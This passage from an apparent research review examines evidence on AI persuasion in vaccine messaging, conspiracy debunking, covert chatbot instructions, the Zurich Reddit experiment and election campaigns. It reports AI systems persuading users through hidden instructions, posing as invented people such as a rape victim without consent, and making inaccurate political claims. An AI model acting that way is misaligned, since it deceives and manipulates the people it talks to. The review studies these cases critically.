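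People in the experiment trusted doctors most (3.98 out of 5), then the CDC (3.77) and AI least (3.10). This order may have changed. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* reports a survey in which only about half of Americans trusted the CDC's advice, down from 75% a few years earlier. An official label may now help a message less than it did, and may make it less persuasive to some readers. A message from a relative or family doctor partly avoids this problem, which is a point in favour of using AI as a coach.

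Improving an existing message seems harder than choosing a good one from many. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) asked ChatGPT to make six vaccine messages from sources such as the World Health Organization more interesting without making them much longer. ChatGPT added exclamation marks and urgent phrases. The researchers then asked people which version of each message they found more convincing. On a scale from −5 (the original is far more convincing) to 5 (ChatGPT's version is far more convincing), the average across 138 valid responses was 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

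Even this small lead may come from the order of the messages. ChatGPT's version averaged 0.79 in the four pairs where it came first and −1.21 in the two where it came second. If coming first helps either version equally, it added about one point, and ChatGPT's rewriting lowered the score by about 0.2. With only six pairs, the difference could also reflect which messages happened to be in which position. The study gives no reason to think that asking a chatbot for a livelier version makes a vaccine message more convincing, and it did not measure whether anyone's view of vaccines changed.

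### Practising the conversation

Nurses and doctors can't answer every hesitant parent with a prepared text, and many have had little training in what to say. *Effectiveness of Online Vaccine Communication Training and Assessment Using Virtual Encounters* (Barton, Calhoun and colleagues, 2026) tested what training can achieve without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 54 junior doctors, most of them in paediatrics, to an online lesson in a method called AIMS or to a different lesson on talking to hesitant families. Before and after the lesson, each doctor had a video consultation with an actor playing a parent who had doubts about a baby's four-month vaccinations.

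AIMS stands for announce, inquire, mirror and secure. The doctor first announces the vaccination in a way that assumes the parent will agree. If the parent hesitates, the doctor asks about their concerns and repeats them back to check for misunderstandings. The doctor offers facts only after this, if they are needed, and then affirms the relationship whether or not the parent has agreed. The daughter might tell her father that she is taking him for his flu jab on Tuesday. If he objected, she would ask what happened last time and tell him what she understood from his answer before correcting anything.

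Doctors who learned AIMS used more of its techniques afterwards. Three paediatricians, who didn't know which lesson each doctor had taken, scored the recordings. The median score rose from 12.7 to 15.0 in the AIMS group and from 13.2 to 13.8 in the other. Doctors' confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.0 in both groups, so the increase probably came from practising with an actor or from taking any lesson at all. The actors rated the two groups' communication alike, and rated neither group higher after the lesson than before.

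The doctors therefore learned the method, but the actors they spoke with didn't find them any better to talk to. The actors could accept or refuse the vaccination at the end. Those decisions would have measured persuasion more directly, but they were not among the trial's outcomes. Barton and colleagues say there are no data yet on whether AIMS raises vaccination rates. Their hospital has still made the lesson a standard part of training, on the grounds that it is at least as good as the usual teaching.

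A language model could take over the roles of actor and teacher in such training. Several groups have built simulated patients, mostly for conversations about subjects other than vaccines. Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, rated 60 conversations between clinicians and simulated patients on how realistic the dialogue was and how useful the feedback was. *Development of a GPT-4–Powered Virtual Simulated Patient and Communication Training Platform* describes a system on which medical students practise discussing abnormal mammogram results. Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, hope that models will represent a wider range of patients than actors can.

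These studies mainly examine whether the tools are realistic and easy to use. That is a sensible first step, since an AI patient can fail in ways an actor rarely does. Chan, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered AI-Assisted Simulated Patient for Nursing Education*, list invented information and breaking character as persistent problems. Doucette, Pateman and colleagues (2024), in *You can push these conversations, but don’t push your patient away*, collected healthcare learners' views on simulation games for vaccine conversations, but did not test whether a game makes learners more persuasive.

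Such a test could reuse the design of the AIMS trial. Researchers could keep the lesson and the actors, and let a random half of the doctors practise between the two with a simulated parent that gives feedback. They could then compare the vaccination records of the two groups' real patients. In an earlier version of the study, the actors refused vaccination outright. The researchers changed the role to a worried parent who was willing to listen, because that is closer to what doctors usually meet. The simulated parent would need to be similarly realistic. Novice counsellors who practised with AI patients tended to learn whatever worked on the simulation, so a parent far more stubborn or obliging than real ones would teach doctors the wrong habits.

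Relatives have fewer options than doctors. They can ask any chatbot to play a vaccine-hesitant father, but the training studies here are about professionals and students. A relative is trying to persuade one person instead of hundreds, and knows him well enough to notice when the chatbot's portrayal is inaccurate.

### Entrenched beliefs

Some people refuse vaccines because they believe a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that there is a plot to hide the harm vaccines do. The closest evidence on such beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which tested a chatbot called DebunkBot. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed, rated how strongly they believed it and explained why. The chatbot then argued against the theory, starting from the reasons each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about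 20% on average.

Jones and Bergen report that Costello and colleagues think the model was persuasive partly because it could address obscure versions of conspiracy theories and offer counterarguments that a typical person wouldn't know. A model used as a coach could supply the same information. If the father mentions a particular vaccine batch or whistle-blower, his daughter has probably never heard of either, but she could ask a model before she replies.

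ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a later experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which conversations with an AI weakened inaccurate beliefs whether participants thought they were talking to AI or to a human. The persuasion therefore doesn't depend on people regarding the AI as neutral or all-knowing. This is somewhat encouraging for AI coaching, since it suggests such arguments might also work when they come from a person. But the experiment didn't test that, because an AI wrote the replies in both cases, with all its usual speed and knowledge.

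Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, are more critical. They read the DebunkBot transcripts and focused on the people who resisted. Some were unmoved, but others were angry, and one was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Some treated the chatbot as a gullible person who believed whatever the authorities said, and others thought liberals had programmed it. Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may strengthen the beliefs they are meant to weaken, or put people off AI in general.

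The transcripts can't settle this, because an angry reply shows that a person disliked the conversation, not that it strengthened their belief in the theory. As Wardle and colleagues acknowledge, researchers still disagree about how often corrections backfire. Even if the conversations help on average, they could harm a minority, and the parents who stopped talking to Sehgal and colleagues' chatbots are a further sign that some people won't put up with being persuaded by a machine. Several of the objections in the transcripts are about the chatbot itself. A daughter who has been coached wouldn't face those, but she might face others, and a quarrel with her would hurt her father more than a quarrel with a chatbot.

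Wardle and colleagues also object that nobody knows what the treatment in these trials consists of. The researchers wrote one paragraph of instructions, and the model produced 1.4 million words of conversation from it, different for every participant. Without being told to, it often asked open questions, affirmed what people said and summarised their views, as counsellors do in motivational interviewing. Randomisation still gives a sound estimate of the average effect of talking to this chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the facts or the chatbot's conversational manner caused the effect. Anyone teaching the method to a person would need to know that.

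### Consent and accuracy

Some ways of promoting vaccines are unacceptable, even though vaccines are good for people. Jones and Bergen's distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation suggests testing whether people understand how and why their beliefs changed and can endorse the change, or instead feel "played". A chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination can pass this test if it is open about its purpose and gives reasons that people can check. However, it is not a neutral adviser, and a parent who thinks it is lacks important information.

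Wardle and colleagues contrast trials, where participants agree to take part, with an experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview forum, where researchers broke the forum's rules by using AI to persuade users who hadn't consented. They call for an independent board to consider which subjects researchers should try to persuade people about. They also warn that publishing transcripts, a common practice in open science, can expose what people said about their health or politics, and that removing names may not be enough to hide who they are.

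Hou and colleagues' trial was careful, but its chatbot dealt only with parents, even though vaccinating a girl in China also requires her own agreement. The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the daughters' autonomy.

An AI coach raises the problem in a different form, because the person being persuaded doesn't know the coach is involved. The father in the running example never agreed to let his daughter paste his messages and medical history into a chatbot. People have always asked friends for advice about their relatives, and few would call that manipulation, but a friend doesn't usually keep a written record. The daughter could easily ask the chatbot for the same help without giving her father's name or most of the details. One rough check on the conversation itself is whether she would be comfortable telling him afterwards how she had prepared for it.

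Accuracy matters more here than in most arguments about policy, because someone may act on a mistake. Hou and colleagues built a database from official Chinese sources, had public health experts verify it, and set up their GPT-4 chatbot to look up relevant passages there before answering, rather than rely on what the model had learned in training. A general-purpose chatbot may lack this protection. In an undated test, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Using artificial intelligence vaccine education* asked an AI which vaccines a six-year-old had missed. Much of the advice was right, but the AI called the flu vaccine optional, did not recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, and seemed to lack information about two newer pneumococcal vaccines.

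The hospital notes that knowledgeable staff may catch such errors. A coach is therefore safer for a nurse to use than for a relative, who is likely to be using it because she doesn't know the answers. The relative can reduce the risk by asking the coach how to raise the subject and getting the medical facts from an official source or the father's doctor.

The same methods could also be used to argue against vaccination. DebunkBot's instructions tell the model to talk a person out of a named belief, and someone could name the belief that vaccines are safe. A sceptical uncle could use a coach to prepare for the same Sunday lunch. The daughter may have some advantage because she has better evidence and a doctor will back her up. But in experiments on other subjects, AI has persuaded people of wrong answers, and making false claims has done little to reduce its success. Some models may refuse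 to help the uncle, depending on their safeguards. A verified database doesn't protect against someone who sets out to mislead, because whoever runs the chatbot decides what goes into it.

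## Do the effects last, and do they appear in everyday life?

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to have a persuasive conversation and asked for their opinion minutes later. In everyday life, people can go months without discussing a given policy, and they have time to forget an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested direct AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. Eight weeks of it had about a tenth of the effect of one conversation in a typical experiment.

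### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to find users. After a month in which people got used to it, 3,160 entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them, chosen at random, used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached, while the other 1,738 used the chatbot without that instruction. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked.

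The hidden instruction told the chatbot to slip in one or two sentences about UBI when a conversation touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to many everyday subjects. They also randomly chose 632 of the people with the ordinary chatbot to have one conversation during the final survey with an AI that openly tried to change their view of UBI. Of these, 514 took the survey.

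| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on a ballot-style question (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |

For the ballot-style question, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote and any other answer as a no. On this measure, the effect of the stealth persuasion could be due to chance. On the broader three-question measure, it was only just distinguishable from zero.

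The effect was small partly because many people never encountered the argument. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. This raised the share to 60%, which would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks. Still, the chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

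### The effect on those who met the argument

To estimate the effect on people who did meet the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in exposure:

**effect per exposed person = effect of the hidden instruction / increase in the share of people exposed**

For this calculation, the researchers counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, since it sometimes mentioned UBI without doing so. The hidden instruction raised the share of people with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. The effect per exposed person is therefore 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations (0.068 using the researchers' unrounded figures). Dividing instead by the 60% who encountered any mention of UBI would give 0.057. The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never encountered the argument, and that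 it made nobody less likely to encounter it.

Lack of exposure was not the only problem, because people who were exposed to the argument moved only about a fifth as far as those in the overt conversation, who moved 0.36 standard deviations. More exposure didn't seem to help either. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings encountered the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

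A sentence or two in a conversation about something else is a much weaker attempt at persuasion than a whole conversation full of facts. The comparison also favours the overt conversation because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards, while a mention of UBI in August could be over a month old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had included an opening to mention UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, the hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations, compared with 0.059 among those with an opening in the last seven days. This suggests that the effect fades within days, but the researchers did this analysis after seeing the main result, and these groups are not random samples.

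Although the chatbot persuaded cautiously, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were all between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, and the group used the chatbot about as much as the others did. A company whose chatbot pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also give more of them a reason to stop using it.

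### What people ask about themselves

The experiment can't show what happens when people raise a political subject themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure gives it a chance to persuade them and wants a full answer. Velez and colleagues argue that such conversations are rare. They cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

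But a small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations over eight weeks concerned the 2026 midterm elections. That was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 users, or nearly one for every two users. Some users probably had several and most had none, and the payments encouraged them to chat more than usual. Still, over a whole campaign, many regular users might ask a chatbot about politics at least once.

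A determined company could also try methods the researchers didn't test, such as training a model to persuade, giving it slanted sources, or steering users in one political direction across many subjects. On the other hand, opinions on UBI should be easier to shift than opinions on abortion or immigration, and the researchers redesigned their platform to create openings for persuasion. The experiment is good evidence against the specific fear that discreetly altering a chatbot's instructions would change its users' minds on an issue.

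A much looser definition of persuasion makes exposure look almost universal. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, had AI models answer simulated users who wanted information or advice. Of the 7,657 replies they examined, all but three contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same questions. But their list of techniques includes encouragement and appeals to logic, so almost any helpful answer would count. Because the users were simulated, the study also couldn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's opinion.

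### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had discussed UK policy in the contest between AI and human experts. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (pp) | Effect 5–10 months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
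| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI had kept about a seventh of its original effect, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4), which was still distinguishable from zero. That lead may remain only because the AI's effect was larger at the start, so it doesn't show that the effects of AI arguments last longer. The upper end of the human interval is about a quarter of the humans' original effect, so they may have kept as large a share as the AI did, or a larger one.

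The effect that remained after ten months is evidence that people in the original experiments weren't only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for so long. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned the follow-up when they registered the studies, but people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

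No one has tested separately how long the benefit of coaching lasts. The follow-up gives one figure for all human persuaders, coached and uncoached. If the debaters' estimated gain of 1.0 point shrank in the same proportion as the AI's effect, about 0.15 points would remain after several months, too small an effect for any realistic trial to detect.

A pilot study by Velez and colleagues gives a better idea of when the effect fades. In July 2026, they asked people to discuss social media with the same chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The immediate result also shows that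 the chatbot could persuade people covertly when the subject did come up.

Some effects may last longer. Costello and colleagues found that DebunkBot's effect on conspiracy beliefs held up for two months. But in 2026, the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to their paper. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the team had found problems in their public dataset and inconsistencies in how they had screened participants. The team says a reanalysis supports the original findings, and a political scientist outside the team reports reproducing the results in two experiments with his students. The concern is therefore mainly a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

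### From opinions to actions

A conversation can also affect what people do straight after it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

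Talking to the persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control conversation. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation an average of 8p more, out of bonuses of between 50p and £4. These are real actions, but they took little effort or money, and the researchers had paid people to listen to the request.

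The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, and the correlation between their effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05. The second compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with so few combinations and strategies, the true correlations could also be fairly strong. The standard formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. These results are a reason not to assume that opinions and actions go together, but they don't prove that the two are unrelated.

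The comparison of strategies gives a clearer reason for doubt, because supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest gain in signatures, 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how to sign added 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies added 23.7. The AI also changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but gained signatures mainly from those who did.

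The Chinese trial of a chatbot for parents similarly found that it increased vaccine bookings without making parents more willing to vaccinate. In the petition study, though, the strategies differed modestly in their effects, and even the least effective one made people considerably more likely to sign.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared how well an AI and professional canvassers raised money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, each chatted by text with members of the public, who then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told the model to explain what a donation achieves.

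People gave 21.3p more after talking to the AI, and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser, than after a neutral conversation. The 14.7p difference between the AI and the canvassers (interval 11.3p to 18.1p) came partly from more people giving and partly from larger gifts. As in the contest over policy, the canvassers were working outside their usual setting.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. That hardly matters for donations collected on the day, but it matters more for regular donations and other actions that people have to repeat without a reminder.

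### The secret experiment on Reddit

To avoid an artificial setting, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Getting people to see the AI's arguments was not a problem, because the posters had asked for counterarguments.

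The researchers described their results in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose one, and the researchers published it from an account that appeared to belong to a person. Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time. The rate was 18% when another model had guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier comments, and 9% for replies from a model trained on successful comments. Human comments earned a delta 3% of the time, so the AI seemed to be three to six times as persuasive.

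These figures are weak evidence, partly because the AI and human replies are hard to compare. The researchers randomly assigned which of the three kinds of AI reply a post received, but not whether it received an AI or a human reply. People choose which posts to answer, and many quickly write a line or two, while the AI accounts posted the best of 16 drafts. The rates for the three kinds of AI reply can be compared more fairly, and they again suggest that personal information adds little.

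Deleted posts also complicate the comparison with humans. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If the three groups were about the same size, the comments on those 478 posts received roughly 70 deltas. If the comments on the deleted posts received none, the overall success rate would be about 7% instead of 15%. The Decoder reports a similar rate for the whole experiment, with 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. That is still higher than the human rate, but a fair comparison would have to treat deleted posts the same way for AI and human comments.

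Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers did not account for bots and trolls on the forum, so some of the AI accounts may have been arguing with other AI. Posters also award deltas publicly to people who have taken the trouble to reply, so a delta may reflect courtesy as well as a change of mind. Nobody checked whether the posters still held their new view a week later.

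According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them, and found an invented identity in 43% and an appeal to personal experience in 65%. Even if the AI did persuade people, the experiment can't separate the effect of its arguments from that of a false life story. The released comments don't settle this either, because they don't show which kind of AI reply each one was.

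Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The researchers said that telling people would have made the study impossible and they had checked every comment for harm. Yet they told the model profiling users that these people had given informed consent. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.

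Before the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university had investigated their complaint and formally warned the lead researcher. It still defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish and withdrew public access to the draft. Other scientists therefore have no full paper to check, and the headline figures come from a short summary written while the experiment was still running.

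### When the persuader already has the listener's attention

The exposure limit that Velez and colleagues found applies to chatbots that must wait for a subject to come up. A coached persuader can raise the subject herself. When the daughter sees her father on Sunday, she can ask about the flu vaccine even if he hasn't mentioned it. She can also spend half an hour on it, whereas the chatbot had two sentences.

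Even when the daughter has her father's attention, he can change the subject, and he probably will if she arrives with a list of facts, since he hates being lectured. She may be tempted to make a passing remark instead, but the chatbot did roughly that with little success. If he notices that she is steering the conversation, he could become warier of her, though he can't replace her as a user can replace a chatbot. A coach might help her find a question he is willing to answer, but no trial has tested whether this gets relatives to discuss a subject they would otherwise avoid.

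Fading effects matter less to her than to a chatbot's owner, at least when she wants to influence a single decision. If her father agrees on Sunday and has the injection on Tuesday, it doesn't matter if he has forgotten her arguments by spring. Persuading him to have next year's vaccine, or changing his opinion of a government policy, may take another conversation. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, so Hackenburg and colleagues name them as a subject for future research.

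Changing opinion on a large scale through coaching depends on persuaders, rather than listeners, seeking out the AI. They have to want to persuade a relative or friend, think of asking an AI for help, and then have the conversation. Suppose, as an invented example, that one adult in 20 did this and each spoke to two people who had no other coached conversation. A tenth of adults would then have been exposed. If coaching made each conversation one point more persuasive, average opinion would move by a tenth of a point, before any fading. The people most likely to seek coaching probably already care most about the subject and have been raising it with others for years.

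## Could AI-assisted persuasion change an election result?

On the evidence so far, AI-assisted persuasion could decide an election only if the race were extremely close. In experiments, a conversation with an AI moves many voters by several points, but campaigns get few people to have one. Under the assumptions below, an AI texting programme that contacted 200,000 people in a district where 300,000 vote would change the margin by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Coaching the campaign's volunteers would change it even less.

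### Arguing for a candidate

Most experiments on direct AI persuasion concern policies, but *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change people's choice of candidate. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, more than 2,000 Americans rated their support for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and said how likely they were to vote. They then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two, and answered again. If a participant favoured the other candidate, the chatbot also tried to make them less likely to vote.

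The chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. The one arguing for Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters, 1.51 points according to 404 Media or 2.3 according to Polskie Radio, citing Czarnek. About a third of the initial effect remained more than a month later.

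The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections, and with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* that across this study and the levers study, AI often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more. Opinions of Harris and Trump moved much less, perhaps because most Americans had made up their minds about both.

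The chatbots arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for Harris, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai suggest that political persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in the information models contain. The pro-Trump chatbots were also less persuasive, but this doesn't show that accuracy helped, because the two sides were trying to persuade different voters.

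*Nature* published the referees' comments on an earlier version of the paper, which covered only the American contests. One referee doubted that a shift of two or three points on a 0–100 scale would matter in a national election, where voters hear many competing messages. Another pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has not changed their vote, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The referees also noted that people willing to chat with a bot in a survey may be unusually open to its arguments, and that nobody had measured turnout or donations.

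The published study addresses some of their other objections because it covers three countries and, by Chen and colleagues' count, 12 models. The difference between preferences and votes is harder to address, because a four-point shift could change many votes among undecided people but none among committed ones.

### Compared with campaign advertising

404 Media describes the 3.9-point shift as four times the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That comparison uses separate studies with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI and advertisements directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found a smaller advantage for AI.

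In August 2025, the researchers recruited 12,988 people for an experiment on two policies. One was letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Participants in this part watched an unrelated video, watched a 30–60 second video of a person arguing for the policy, or chatted with an AI that argued for it. The human video raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 20.3, about one and a half times as much.

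The AI argued against the other policy, a $15 federal minimum wage. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used a result from an earlier study, in which a video had an effect of 9.7 points. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, this fell to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the AI. The adjustment nearly doubled the AI's apparent lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7, so the immigration result is more reliable.

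Even that comparison involves unequal amounts of attention. The typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the AI, which takes much longer to read than a short video takes to watch. A campaign can also show its video to millions of people who would never agree to chat with an AI.

| Model | Effect on immigration (pp) | Effect on minimum wage (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
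| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human video | 13.5 | 5.9 (borrowed) |

All four models argued the assigned side in every conversation. On immigration, the most and least persuasive models were 3.6 points apart, so a campaign's choice of model would matter less than its choice between a chat and a video. In November 2025, the researchers tested newer models on another 6,157 people, with the AI always arguing against the person's view. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

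The study also complicates the finding that facts make AI persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the instruction that had worked best in the levers study, which was to supply information. In their first experiment it made no clear difference overall, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A campaign can't assume that instructions that worked with one model will work with another.

### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

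American campaigns used direct AI persuasion in 2026, mainly by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes several companies that sell bots trained to sound like a candidate. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had roughly half that number.

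CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, used one. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want, but told CBS News that the bots were another way to make voters feel heard.

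It is hard to say how common this was. Vendors told NPR that their clients don't like to go public, partly because they are unsure how voters will react. Experts said that Republicans had adopted AI faster than Democrats.

There is less evidence that campaigns used AI as a persuasion coach. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, told NPR that AI could guide volunteers, but he considers it unethical to have AI talk to voters. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, trains candidates and campaign staff to use AI. Neither example shows how many volunteers had such help or whether they became more persuasive.

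Campaigns also have a reason to influence what general-purpose chatbots tell voters about candidates. Marketing firms already offer to improve how their clients appear in AI answers, much as they do for search results. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, give an idea of what a campaign could achieve. The non-profit commissioned a study of 1.57 million citations in AI answers about 63 close races. Campaign websites made up only 4.6% of the citations, while local and regional news made up 17%. When the question repeated an attack on a Democratic candidate, the share from local news rose to 31%.

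A campaign that wants more favorable answers from chatbots may therefore do best by getting covered by the local paper, as campaigns have long tried to do. But how often chatbots cite a source doesn't show how much it affected their answers, and a campaign's own website may matter more in a race that reporters don't cover.

None of this shows that AI changed any votes. The companies count messages and conversations, but a voter may have a long conversation with a bot out of loneliness, or to make it say something foolish, without being persuaded. A campaign could test whether its messages change votes by texting a random half of its list and then surveying both halves. An effect on turnout would be easier to check, because American states record who voted, though not whom they voted for.

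The assessments published after the vote don't fill this gap. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises a meeting of researchers held a few days before the election. It discusses the accuracy of AI answers and the difficulties election officials face, but gives no estimate of AI's effect on any result. No study published by the end of November appears to give one.

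### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Voters who ask a chatbot about the election start the conversation themselves, so the chatbot doesn't have the texting programmes' problem of getting a reply. In October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of these users, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*). The users who wanted suggestions make up about 3% of all adults.

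An earlier poll, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), suggested more interest, finding in May that 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Some of them may not have followed through, and registered voters are probably more interested in politics than other adults. Both figures leave out people who read AI summaries above their search results but don't think of that as asking a chatbot.

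Bode and Groome report an analysis of conversations with Grok and ChatGPT, which found that people asked for political facts much more often than for judgements. But chatbots sometimes give voting advice. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reports that they were recommending candidates. In a test by NPR, McQue's employer, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

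Estimates of how often chatbots get election facts wrong vary widely:

- An audit described by Bode and Groome found that most answers on when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time.
- In Innovating for the Public Good's October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.
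- De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found that 29% of answers in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. They judged that 12% could seriously mislead a voter.
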